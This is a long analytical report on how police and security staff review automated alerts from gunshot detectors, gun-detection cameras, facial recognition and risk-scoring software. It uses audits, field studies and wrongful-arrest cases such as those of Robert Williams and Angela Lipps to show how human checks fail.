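City auditors have found that few alerts from gunshot-detection microphones lead to a confirmed shooting. Chicago's inspector general reported in 2021 that police had found evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of 50,176 alerts, or 9%. A 2024 audit by New York City's comptroller covered several months of alerts. In one of those months, June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 unfounded, and could not tell what had happened in the other 771.

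SoundThinking replies that a lack of evidence doesn't mean nobody fired. A gunman can pick up his cartridge cases, a revolver doesn't eject them, and witnesses may not want to talk. The company claims 97% accuracy, a figure that depends largely on police customers reporting mistakes.

These figures don't contradict each other, because each side counts the unexplained cases in its own favor. In New York, between 13% and 95% of the alerts were right, depending on how many of the 771 unexplained cases were real shootings. Recounting can't narrow that range much. A test that mixed controlled gunfire with fireworks and other bangs would show how well the software and its reviewers tell them apart, but not how common each sound is on a particular street.

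An officer sent to an alert must therefore treat it as a possible shooting, knowing he will probably find nothing. The audits show that alerts rarely yield evidence, which is relevant to whether a city should pay for them, but the audits cannot show how often the reviewer was wrong.

### A packet of crisps at Kenwood High School

A reviewer can also judge an alert correctly and still fail to prevent harm. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, holding a packet of crisps. Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert software to search the pictures from 7,000 cameras for guns, and it flagged the packet as a possible weapon.

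The Baltimore news site The Banner published the school system's timeline:

- At 7:04 p.m. the software sent an alert for review.
- Between 7:05 and 7:06 the reviewers looked at the picture and cancelled the alert.
- At 7:17 the school's principal, Kate Smith, reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. School hours were over, so he or she called the local police station.
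- At 7:23 police arrived, having received a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Officers drew their guns, handcuffed Allen and searched him. They found no weapon.

According to East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*, three people had cancelled the alert: the school system's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager, and a safe schools facilitator who worked with the county police. So someone who worked with the police knew the alert was false about 15 minutes before officers arrived with guns drawn.

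An Omnilert spokesman told The Banner that the company's own monitoring team had also reviewed a picture of "what appeared to be a firearm". He said it closely resembled a gun, and in Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun* he blamed the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way Allen was holding it. Allen, who says police showed him the picture, thought it looked like a bag of chips. The company refused to release the picture, so outsiders can't judge whether it was hard to interpret or the team was careless, though the school system's reviewers rejected it within two minutes.

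The failure came after the review. Under the school system's procedure, only its safety department was supposed to validate an alert and call the police. Principals and other staff received alerts and cancellations only for information. The Banner reported that a spokeswoman initially said Smith had not known about the cancellation. But Smith knew the software had flagged a possible gun at her school, and she told an officer who could summon armed police. The report that reached the patrol officers described a suspicious person with a weapon. It left out the two facts they most needed, that software had made the identification and that people had already rejected it.

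A principal would understandably call, because pupils may die if she ignores a real gun, and if she reports a false one, she expects an officer to check. Each person who passes on a warning can reason this way, which makes an alert much harder to stop than to start. The school system's plan relied on everyone who saw the alert also seeing and understanding the cancellation. It would have been safer to send the principal nothing until the reviewers had finished, though this would have meant a delay of a minute or two if the gun was real.

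Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had worked as designed, and the county's schools superintendent said it "did what it was supposed to do", according to GovTech. The software did so if its job is only to ask for a review, but the whole arrangement failed in its purpose of sending armed officers to guns and not to teenagers eating crisps. Allen's grandfather asked whether the software had flagged Allen because he is Black. The school system answered that alerts depend on objects, not individuals. That is how the software is supposed to work, but it doesn't establish whether the software mistakes objects for guns more often when some people are holding them.

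Afterwards, the school system told administrators to contact a senior safety official if an alert worried them and promised to remind staff of the procedure in their annual training. County police said they would remind school officers what to do after hours. Both organisations mentioned cases in which Omnilert had helped prevent bad outcomes, but neither published figures to compare these with its false alerts.

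### Letting software close the alert

Some suppliers of control-room software now offer AI agents that make the first decision on an alert. The agent checks the image, and may also check another camera or a list of staff on duty, then either closes the alert or passes it to a person. Such agents are an obvious option for control rooms like the one in Cannes, where operators never opened almost a third of the alerts. An agent that recognised maintenance workers and cleaning machines could have saved SNCF's operators a lot of work.

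Suppliers often advertise how many alerts their product removes, but that number is nearly worthless by itself, since an agent that closed every alert would remove 100% of them. A buyer also needs to know how many useful alerts the agent would close, which is hard to measure because useful alerts are so rare. RATP's Olympic alerts included only 14. An agent that wrongly closed one useful alert in ten would still have about a 23% chance of leaving all 14 open, so even a perfect score on a month of real alerts from a major transport network would be weak evidence that the agent was safe. An independent tester would have to stage incidents, as the French committee wanted, and would need many of them.

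An agent also changes which mistake the operator is likely to make. She no longer has to decide whether to act on hundreds of doubtful alerts, so the cry-wolf effect should weaken. But she doesn't see the alerts that the agent closes, so if it closes one about a real incident, she has to notice the incident without a prompt. The airport screeners looked at every image and still missed most of the bombs that didn't trigger an alarm. A control-room operator with thousands of cameras usually won't be looking at the right picture.

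## What do police officers do with alerts and risk scores in practice?

An officer who stops someone after a facial recognition alert can check who the person is, so she usually learns within minutes whether the alert was right, while a control-room operator may never find out. Researchers who watch these stops can therefore count how often the human review worked under real conditions, when officers had only seconds to decide.

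Two teams watched British police use live facial recognition. One spent more than 50 hours with London's police at their last six test deployments, from June 2018 to February 2019. The other spent 35 hours with South Wales Police, whose deployments ran from mid-2017 to March 2018. Fussey, Davies and Innes later combined the findings in *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*. Both forces used older algorithms and lower thresholds than London uses now, so the error rates are out of date, but officers may still have the same habits.

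### How often London's officers were right

In a 2019 report for the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project at the University of Essex, Fussey and Murray analysed 42 alerts from the London deployments. Officers rejected 16 alerts and acted on 26. They lost four of the 26 people in the crowd and checked the identity of the other 22.

| Deployment | Alerts | Rejected | Lost in the crowd | Wrong person stopped | Right person stopped |
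|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Officers stopped the right person in only 36% of their stops. The operators were supposed to accept a match "on the balance of probability", meaning it was more likely to be right than wrong. Since some matches are obvious, officers who met that standard should have been right in well over half of their stops.

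Nobody checked the 16 people whom officers rejected, but if all were false matches, the review still raised the share of correct matches from 21% to 36%. On the same assumption, officers acted on 14 of 30 false matches, or nearly half. The untrained volunteers in the experiments with difficult pairs of photographs accepted between a fifth and a quarter of false matches.

Fussey and Murray attribute this to a tendency to defer to the algorithm, which is probably part of the explanation. No officer rejected an alert until midway through the third deployment the researchers observed. At one briefing, officers heard that an alert should never be the only sign of a match, but also that the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist. The officers in the van adopted a policy of stopping the person when they disagreed about a match.

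But the officers had a harder task than the volunteers. They had to compare a police photograph with a picture of somebody walking past a camera, and they were often in a hurry. The counts alone don't show which officers saw a difference and ignored it and which saw none.

### The score outperformed the reviewers

The Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project published the similarity score for every alert in four deployments in Soho and Romford, where officers completed 17 stops. All nine stops of the wrong person followed a score of 0.60 or less, while six of the eight correct stops followed a score of 0.61 or more. A threshold of 0.61, instead of the supplier's recommended 0.55, would have prevented all nine wrong stops but also two correct ones.

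A small change to the alert threshold would apparently have prevented more mistakes than the officers did. But a good threshold is easy to pick after seeing the results, and another day's alerts would not have divided so neatly.

South Wales operators learned in training to ignore the scores and look at the faces. They often read high scores aloud anyway, and in London a high score was sometimes the deciding factor in whether to stop someone. Given these numbers, relying on high scores was defensible. But reviewers are there to notice what the software has missed, and if they rely on the score, they add nothing that a stricter threshold couldn't.

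An officer who compares the two pictures in a facial recognition alert might notice that they show different people. In Soho, an officer accepted a match almost instantly, found that neither his radio nor his tablet worked, and chased the wrong man across Leicester Square on foot. When officers looked at the pictures again, they saw that the man on the watchlist had moles on his face, that the other man didn't, and that the two men's eyes were different colours.

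### Too little time and too little to do

Where officers stood largely determined how long the reviewer had to think. At Stratford, they waited under the cameras or a few metres behind them, so a person who triggered an alert walked past the officers within seconds. Standing further away would have given the reviewer more time, but officers would have been more likely to lose the person. Sometimes staff in the van radioed a description to officers on the street while the reviewers were still deciding whether the match was right. Each time, officers tried to stop the person, even when the reviewers eventually decided that the match was wrong.

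Acting quickly sometimes helped. At the second Soho deployment, two officers were looking at the same alert. One gradually concluded that the ages of the two men in it didn't fit, but the other had already left the van and caught the flagged man, who turned out to be the day's only confirmed match. If the officers had taken longer to review the alert, they would probably have let him go.

Boredom may have mattered too. The second Stratford deployment lasted ten hours and produced one alert, which matched a woman to somebody listed for serious firearms offences. Officers quickly went after her, lost her in a shopping centre, found her again on the centre's cameras and discovered that she was the wrong person. Fussey and colleagues suggest that bored officers may welcome an alert as a chance to do something. This is plausible, but they had no similar deployment with busier officers for comparison.

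Facial recognition software in Cardiff raised 2,632 alerts around the 2017 Champions League football final, and operators judged only 78 credible. Many of the watchlist photographs were of poor quality, and the system could take 90 seconds to show an alert. One operator who got no correct alerts in his van came to trust the system less, while colleagues elsewhere in the city were making arrests with it. His loss of trust resembles the cry-wolf effect among airport screeners, in which repeated false alarms make people less responsive to later ones.

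### A second reviewer who could only add stops

At Romford, street officers carried phones that received each alert at the same time as the van. The phones also showed possible matches below the threshold, so the street officers saw weaker candidates than the trained operators did. Police intended the phones partly as a second check, which should have reduced mistakes.

The officers on the street never turned down a match that the operators in the van had accepted, but they often stopped people whose matches the operators had rejected or were still considering. A second reviewer makes a check stricter only if both reviewers have to agree. Suppose two reviewers judge independently and each would accept 30% of false matches. Then 9% of false matches lead to a stop if both must agree, compared with 51% if either can order one.

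At the second Romford deployment, street officers made the decision in at least five cases. Two of the people were wanted, including one whose match staff in the van had rejected. The other three were not wanted, including a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street, where he was visibly distressed. Staff in the van rejected his match only after the officers had stopped him.

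### Whom officers come to suspect

An officer who stops someone on her own initiative has usually noticed something, such as a man trying car doors. With live facial recognition, the software flags the person first, and the officer then decides whether she agrees. Fussey and colleagues describe these officers as intermediaries whom the alert has already primed to see a suspect. They call this "bureaucratic suspicion" because it rests on police records about the person rather than on what the person is doing.

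Watchlist records go out of date, but a match still counts as a success for the software and the reviewer if it identifies the right person. Of the eight people officers correctly identified in London, one was no longer wanted, and they let him go. Another said the courts had already dealt with the offence on the watchlist, and officers arrested him for a lesser one.

Some officers also considered the listed offence when deciding whether two faces matched. Volunteers made the same mistake in the experiment with candidates' criminal records.

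At one Stratford deployment, officers stopped a man because of how he reacted to a nearby knife detector, then decided he had done nothing wrong. Minutes later the cameras wrongly matched him to someone on the watchlist, and he had to prove his identity again despite the first officers' decision.

Police also became suspicious of people the cameras had not matched to anybody. At the first Romford deployment, they stopped people who covered their faces or avoided the cameras, and fined one man £90 after he protested. Arrests of people who refused to walk past the cameras took up so many officers that the deployment ended early. A person might avoid a police camera because he is wanted or because he values his privacy, so avoiding one is weak evidence of guilt.

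Urquhart and Miranda (2022) interviewed 26 frontline officers for *Policing faces* and found concern and scepticism about live facial recognition, along with some optimism about its future.

### Has the review improved?

No published study seems to have repeated these observations with the newer software. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) found that British police deployments had not ensured a reliable "human in the loop", but it covered the early years too.

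The best later evidence comes from a court case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). London's threshold was 0.6 from January 2020 until police raised it to 0.62 and then 0.64 in July 2024. From 11 September to the end of 2024, the system raised 453 alerts, none of them false. From January to 10 October 2025, it raised 12 false alerts, and in four of them police had no contact with the person.

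So about eight of the 12 false alerts still led to some contact, compared with roughly half in the early trials. The numbers are tiny, and officers may have lost some of the other four people in the crowd, but there is no sign that reviewers have become better at catching false matches. London's police now stop far fewer people by mistake mainly because the software sends them far fewer false alerts. The false matches that remain should be harder to spot, as the experiments with stricter thresholds found.

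### Shaun Thompson

Some of those remaining mistakes involve relatives. On 23 February 2024, police near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after cameras matched him to a picture of his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother, who was accused of breaching bail after allegedly causing Thompson grievous bodily harm.

Holgate and Farbey record that the officers doubted whether Thompson was the man on the watchlist but questioned him anyway and made him prove his identity. When he refused to let them take his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after they looked up his brother's details on the Police National Computer and he showed them a picture of his passport on his phone. The stop lasted almost 30 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*.

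The officers suspected they had the wrong man, so this was not a simple case of automation bias. But because of the alert, they continued the stop and expected Thompson to prove his identity. Someone without a passport on his phone might have been taken to a police station despite the officers' doubts.

A count of accepted and rejected alerts would not reveal that the officers had doubts. It would show only one false alert that officers discovered by talking to the person, which is how the system is supposed to work. To detect those doubts, researchers would need a record of what the officers thought before and during the stop.

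Police later paid Thompson a settlement, though he and a campaigner lost their challenge to the force's revised policy. A stricter threshold might have prevented his stop, but it can't reliably tell brothers apart.

### Alerts that go straight to a phone

In New Orleans, police removed the control-room review. Project NOLA, a private non-profit, runs a network of cameras in the city, more than 200 of which could recognise faces. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that, since early 2023, Project NOLA's software had sent possible matches directly to officers' phones through an app, with the person's name and location. Officers used these alerts in dozens of arrests.

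A 2022 city ordinance had limited facial recognition to searches for particular suspects in violent crimes, and required police to send their pictures to a state-run centre where trained examiners compared the faces. With the app, however, the officer who received the alert was the first person in the police to judge the match and could also be the one making the arrest. The arrangement at Romford was the same, except that people in a van there could disagree with the officer.

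Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, had the automatic alerts stopped in April 2025 while the department checked whether they were legal. The department said that it did not own, rely on or condone Project NOLA's AI systems, which is hard to reconcile with officers using the app for two years. Bryan Lagarde, who runs Project NOLA, told the Associated Press that his staff still received alerts and passed them on by phone and message. Alerts therefore went through a person again before reaching officers, but that person worked for neither the police nor the state centre. The city council then considered a law to allow live facial recognition.

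US immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs for a match and returns a name and other details. The officer chooses whom to scan, so there is no watchlist alert to review. 404 Media, the news site that revealed the app in June 2025, later reported that people could not refuse a scan and that the government could keep the resulting photographs for 15 years.

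Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' homeland security committee, said that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officials had told the committee that an apparent match in the app was a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer could ignore a birth certificate showing that the person was American. This is his account, not a published ICE rule. The Department of Homeland Security has defended the app as lawful and said that it uses a high threshold.

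If officers follow that approach, they use the app without checking its matches. The police in London let Thompson go because they accepted evidence that contradicted the match. An officer who treats the match as definitive has no reason to look at such evidence. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that an officer had scanned the same woman twice during a raid in Oregon and got two different names, at least one of which must have been wrong. Illinois and Chicago sued the department that month, partly over its use of the app.

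Police in South Wales and Gwent have a phone app that uses facial recognition to identify a person who can't or won't give a name, according to *Police use of facial recognition*. An officer might use it to find a drunk man's address and take him home. The officer must already have a reason to speak to the person. But the result is only a suggested identity, and someone who is unable to speak can't correct it if it's wrong.

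### A risk rating that officers rarely change

Officers can't check a risk score against a photo or a passport. Spain has used such scores in domestic violence cases since 2007. An officer interviews the victim and fills in a questionnaire, and software called VioGén rates the risk of further violence. The rating helps determine how much protection the victim gets. The officer can raise it but not lower it.

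Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the software's risk rating in about 95% of cases. After Lobna Hemid reported her husband for violence in Madrid, police accepted a low rating for her, and she went home without further protection. He killed her seven weeks later, in January 2022.

The New York Times examined court documents about 98 women killed by partners or former partners after a VioGén assessment. The software had rated the risk as negligible or low for 55 of them. This doesn't prove that the ratings are useless, because if most women get a low rating, many of the killings will be among them even if each is in much less danger than a woman with a high rating. Judging the ratings requires comparing the rates of harm at each level. The killings do show that keeping a low rating is a decision with serious consequences, and that an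 officer shouldn't treat it as reassurance.

The interior ministry introduced a new version without the lowest rating in January 2025. This protects some women when an officer accepts a score that is too low, but it doesn't help officers recognise when a score is too low.

### Advice that fits what an officer already thinks

Officers may also keep a rating because they agree with it. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested this in *'Just like I thought'* (2023), an experiment where Dutch police officers used a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system. Its recommendations either matched or contradicted the officers' intuitive professional judgement, and came with or without an explanation.

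Officers trusted and followed the recommendations more when they matched what the officers already thought. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. These officers did not follow the software blindly, which is encouraging if their own judgement is good. But if an officer and the software have the same bias about a neighbourhood, she will follow the bad advice and feel that she has checked it. She may also reject good advice that would have corrected her.

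This differs from the experiments with labelled faces, where people shifted towards whichever answer they saw. Both findings can be true, because most people have no strong view about whether two blurred photos show the same man, while an experienced officer usually has a strong view about where to find trouble.

### Patrol predictions

Some officers barely use predictions. A police captain in Plainfield, New Jersey, said he didn't think his department had used Geolitica's prediction software often, if at all. In 2023, The Markup and Wired examined 23,631 predictions the company had made for the department in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a later report of the predicted type of crime. The journalists looked only at places the police had not patrolled, so patrols can't have made the predictions fail by deterring crime.

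An earlier trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistically significant effect on property crime. Researchers from RAND, an American research institute, reported that police districts had not followed the planned programme consistently, so it is unclear whether the predictions were poor or officers did too little with them.

Officers can also use a prediction for something other than its stated purpose. Chicago's police used software to list the people with the highest predicted risk of being involved in gun violence, supposedly to prevent it. Another RAND evaluation, in 2016, found that people on the list were no less likely than similar people to become victims of a shooting, but were more likely to be arrested for one. The researchers suspected that police used the list to look for suspects after shootings. Officers had received little guidance on how to use it.

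### What an override rate can and can't show

An override is a human decision that departs from the system's output. Critics often cite a low override rate, such as the 5% for VioGén, as evidence that people defer to software. It might be, but a good reviewer working with good software would also produce a low rate. The rate combines three things:

override rate = (1 − w) × R + w × C

Here w is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, R is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects, and C is the share of wrong outputs that she rejects.

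Three reviewers could each override 50 of 1,000 outputs, a rate of 5%, and leave very different numbers of errors. The first has software that is wrong 50 times, and she corrects every error. The second has the same software but picks 50 outputs at random, so she corrects two or three errors and wrongly overrides about 47 correct answers. The third has software that is wrong 200 times, and she never overrides a correct answer but catches only a quarter of the errors.

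A high rejection rate can be just as misleading as a low one. South Wales operators rejected 97% of alerts around the Champions League final, but none of the six at a Liam Gallagher concert six months later, in December. The rate fell because the force had improved its pictures and its algorithm, not because operators had become less willing to question the software. London's officers rejected 38% of alerts in the early trials, which suggests independent judgment, yet most of their stops were of the wrong person.

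Another problem with VioGén's 95% rate is that it includes cases where an officer thought the software's rating was too high but couldn't lower it, because officers can only raise ratings.

Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens told a House of Lords committee in 2021 that police should monitor how often, and in what circumstances, users depart from a tool's advice, according to Computer Weekly. The circumstances are more useful than the frequency, because a police force can't tell deference from justified agreement without knowing whether the output was right, both when the reviewer accepted it and when she rejected it. For face alerts, this means including some pairs of images that the force already knows to be matches or non-matches, since officers can't stop everyone whose alert they rejected to check who they are.

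Recording the reviewer's own answer before she sees the software's also helps distinguish deference, where she changes a correct answer to match a wrong output, from a mistake she had already made herself. The time-pressure experiment with faces recorded both answers. London's operators see only the pairs that the software has matched, so they have no first answer to compare.

Officers' changes to risk scores are harder to evaluate, because a successful intervention can make the original score look correct. Suppose the software rates a woman as low risk, but an officer raises the rating and police protect her. If her husband then stays away, the low rating looks right even if the protection prevented an attack. Where cases are assigned to officers roughly at random, for example by who is on duty, researchers can compare women whose officers often raise ratings with women whose officers seldom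 do. Fewer repeat attacks in the first group would suggest that the other officers accept too many low ratings. Researchers would still need to check which women benefited, because the extra protection might also have helped women whose ratings were right.

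## How does a false match become a wrongful arrest?

Someone police stop after a live alert can often prove who they are within minutes, but a false match from a database search can go uncorrected for months, because detectives may build a case before they meet the suspect. In the United States, several innocent people have gone to jail this way, some for crimes committed hundreds of miles from their homes.

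Much of the evidence about these arrests comes from lawsuits. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, represented Robert Williams and Robert Dillon and supported Porcha Woodruff's case. Its court papers give one side's account, but they also quote police notes, warrant applications and sworn testimony.

### Robert Williams

On 2 October 2018, a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The shop's camera filmed him, but the light was poor, his hat hid part of his face and he never looked directly at the lens, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in the Williams case. Detroit police sent a still from the video to the Michigan State Police for a search.

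In the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), the examiner who ran the March 2019 search testified that the system returned either 243 candidates from the state's photographs or none. She went down the list comparing eyes, noses, mouths and ears with those in the probe. If the probe was clear, the right person was usually in the top 25, but with a poor one she typically looked at up to 150 candidates. She wrote reports only on comparisons that produced a lead, so a detective could not learn from them how many close look-alikes she had rejected.

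Coulson chose the ninth candidate, a photograph from an expired driving licence belonging to Williams, a Black man who lived in a Detroit suburb. The search did not return his current licence photograph. If the gallery held both photographs, its absence from the results was a warning sign that the thief might not be in the gallery. Coulson regarded the result as a lead, and objected when a lawyer said Williams had been "identified".

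The detective, Donald Bussa, put Williams's current licence photograph in a line-up with five others. Another detective showed it to a security consultant for the shop, while Bussa stood a few feet behind. The consultant was not there on the day of the theft and had only watched the video. She knew that the lead came from facial recognition, and she had a still from the video in front of her as she chose. A line-up is supposed to test a witness's memory, but the consultant was repeating the earlier face comparison with the same poor picture.

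Bussa's warrant request mentioned the facial recognition hit but left out that the consultant had not been in the shop and that the licence had expired. It also left out a number plate from other thefts that police thought the same man had probably committed. The plate had no connection to Williams. According to the complaint, Bussa never checked where Williams had been. Williams had been driving home from work outside Detroit.

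Police arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters on 9 January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*, citing an ACLU complaint, reports that an officer conceded during questioning that "the computer must have gotten it wrong". Prosecutors dismissed the case, and Detroit's police chief at the time called Bussa's work "clearly sloppy". The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes this as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false face recognition match. The city settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024.

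Detroit police had made such a mistake before. In July 2019, they arrested Michael Oliver on suspicion of snatching a phone, after Bussa took a distorted still from the victim's video and had it searched. Prosecutors dropped the charges within weeks, but police still arrested Williams about five months after Oliver. Oliver spent "more than 2 days" in jail according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* and three days according to the ACLU, perhaps because they count part of a day differently.

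### Porcha Woodruff

In the next Detroit case, the witness was the victim, who was a better witness but still picked the wrong person. After a carjacking and robbery in January 2023, police searched a picture from security video, and the software returned an old custody photograph of Porcha Woodruff. Police used a different picture of her in the line-up, from an old driving licence, although a newer licence photograph existed. Argueta and colleagues report that the victim picked Woodruff. The age of the photograph matters because an old one can look more like the culprit than the suspect does now.

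Woodruff was heavily pregnant, which the victim had not mentioned when describing the carjacker. The warrant application relied only on the search and the line-up, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024). Police arrested her in February 2023 and held her for about 11 hours. The investigating officer realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody, so visiting her before the arrest would probably have prevented it. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

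### Robert Dillon

Just before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next day, an officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's security video on a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe that police used these photographs for the face recognition search instead of taking better images from the video file, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his case.

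The Jacksonville sheriff's office ran the search on behalf of the smaller police force in Jacksonville Beach. On 15 December, one of its sergeants emailed the result to the investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, whose notes record "a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon. The lawyers believe the email did not include a warning that the match was only a lead, or the number of other candidates.

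Dillon caught crabs for a living in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. O'Connell phoned him that afternoon. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. His denial alone didn't clear him, but O'Connell could have compared the scar with the video. According to the complaint, O'Connell didn't, and he left the call out of his file.

O'Connell asked for number-plate records, which showed that cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This was weak evidence of innocence, because cameras can miss a car and a person can travel in someone else's. The restaurant's manager had given O'Connell stronger evidence. She told him she had seen the suspect several times before and called him a regular customer, which was unlikely to be true of a man who lived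 300 miles away.

In January 2024, an officer showed the manager a line-up that included Dillon, and she wrote that she was 100% sure he was the man. She had been busy on the night of the incident and had not heard everything the man said to the girl, although she might reasonably have expected to recognise a regular customer. Police never showed the girl the line-up.

The investigation then stopped for six months. When O'Connell applied for a warrant on 31 July, he included the "93% match" and the manager's choice. He left out the phone call, the number-plate search, the distance to Dillon's home and the description of the suspect as a regular. A judge signed the warrant the next day.

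A deputy arrested Dillon on 26 August 2024. He spent a night in jail, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest. (The complaint gives 69 days, but this doesn't match its own dates.)

Jacksonville Beach police commented only that prosecutors decide whether to proceed with a warrant. This is true, but prosecutors and judges depend heavily on what the police tell them. T.K. Waters, the sheriff whose sergeant had sent the result, said that if anyone offered a facial recognition hit as grounds for an arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office.

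### Jalil Richardson

In 2026, the year after Waters made that remark, his office had Jalil Richardson arrested after an "85 percent match". A man had bought a car from a stranger in a Jacksonville car park in April 2025 and then found out it was stolen. Investigators ran a search with pictures from the car park's cameras, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. They also showed a line-up to a witness and his brother.

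Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work when the stranger sold the car. He spent 86 days in jail, 33 in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville. He lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

The sheriff's office replied that it was "incorrect to assume that facial recognition was the deciding factor". The only other investigative step that Reason could identify was the line-up, and Richardson was in it because of the search. The office's statement could still be true in a narrow sense, if detectives would not have arrested him without the line-up.

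### Why an 85% match is not an 85% chance

A score of 85% measures how alike two pictures are on the scale of one particular algorithm. The chance that they show the same person also depends on how many strangers are in the gallery and whether the culprit is there at all. Suppose police count everybody who scores at least 85% over many searches. Then:

share who are the right person = qH ÷ (qH + Gp)

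Here q is the chance that the culprit is in the gallery, and H is the chance that his photograph scores at least 85% if he is in it. G is the number of photographs of other people, and p is the chance that a given one of them scores at least 85%.

As an invented example, suppose the culprit is in the gallery for half of all searches, and when he is, his photograph scores at least 85% nine times out of ten. Suppose also that a stranger's photograph scores that high only once in ten million comparisons. With a gallery of 40,000 photographs, about 99% of those scoring at least 85% would show the culprit.

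With a gallery of 40 million, only about 10% of the candidates returned would be the culprit, because each search would also return an average of four strangers. The Florida gallery available to Jacksonville's sheriff's office is roughly that size, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. If police looked only at the highest-scoring candidate, they would be right more than 10% of the time but still wrong more than half the time, because half the searches would not return the culprit.

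The score would be 85% in both galleries. A judge who reads "93% match" in a warrant application can't tell which situation applies, and could easily think it means a 7% chance of error.

Evidence about the suspect then changes the probability again. Reliable time cards showing that Richardson was at work 400 miles away should make it very unlikely that he sold the car, even if the face match alone looked strong.

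### Angela Lipps and the fake ID card

Police can also arrest the wrong person because they misunderstand which picture the software searched. In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to take thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo, North Dakota. Charging documents stated that facial recognition had identified Angela Lipps, of Tennessee, as the woman in the security videos, according to FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*.

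The following March, Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, gave a different account. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had searched the photograph on the fake card, and Fargo's detectives had wrongly assumed that the search also covered the security pictures. Zibolski acknowledged in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that the person using a fake card might not be the person pictured on it. It is unclear whether the photograph showed Lipps or somebody who looked like her.

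A Fargo detective compared the match with Lipps's licence photograph and social media pictures, but this comparison could not show whether the match was correct. West Fargo police had the same lead in a similar case of their own and decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone.

US marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025, and she got out on 24 December, after 163 days in jail. She spent 108 of those days in a Tennessee jail, according to Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*, which leaves about 55 in North Dakota.

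PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports that the detective on the case didn't learn until 5 December that Lipps had arrived in North Dakota more than a month earlier. He needed her lawyer's permission to interview her, which took another two weeks. Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, at the time of the fraud. Prosecutors agreed to dismiss the charges on 23 December, but could bring them again. Zibolski apologised for the damage to public trust, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open.

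In another Jacksonville case, a correct match led to a wrongful arrest. According to Biometric Update, a sex offender copied two photographs from the Facebook page of a 38-year-old supermarket assistant manager and sent them to an undercover officer through a dating app. Police searched the photographs, identified the manager, and arrested him. A court later ordered him to live apart from his children. A more accurate algorithm or a better examiner could not have prevented this, because either would have confirmed that he was the man in the photographs.

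### What the cases have in common

| Person | Picture searched | Who saw the line-up | What didn't fit | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Dim still from a shop video | Consultant who had only seen the video | Driving home from work; number plate from related thefts | About 30 hours |
| Woodruff | Security video | Victim | Visibly pregnant | About 11 hours |
| Dillon | Probably phone photographs of a screen | Restaurant manager | Lived 300 miles away; suspect was a regular | One night |
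| Richardson | Car-park video | Witness and his brother | At work 400 miles away | 86 days |
| Lipps | Photograph on a fake ID card | No line-up reported | Bank records from 1,200 miles away | 163 days |

In each case, somebody compared the faces again after the search, and police treated this second comparison as confirmation. Four of the five cases involved a line-up, as did more than half of the 15 American cases that the ACLU has counted. As in the experiment with look-alikes, the witnesses may only have repeated the software's mistake.

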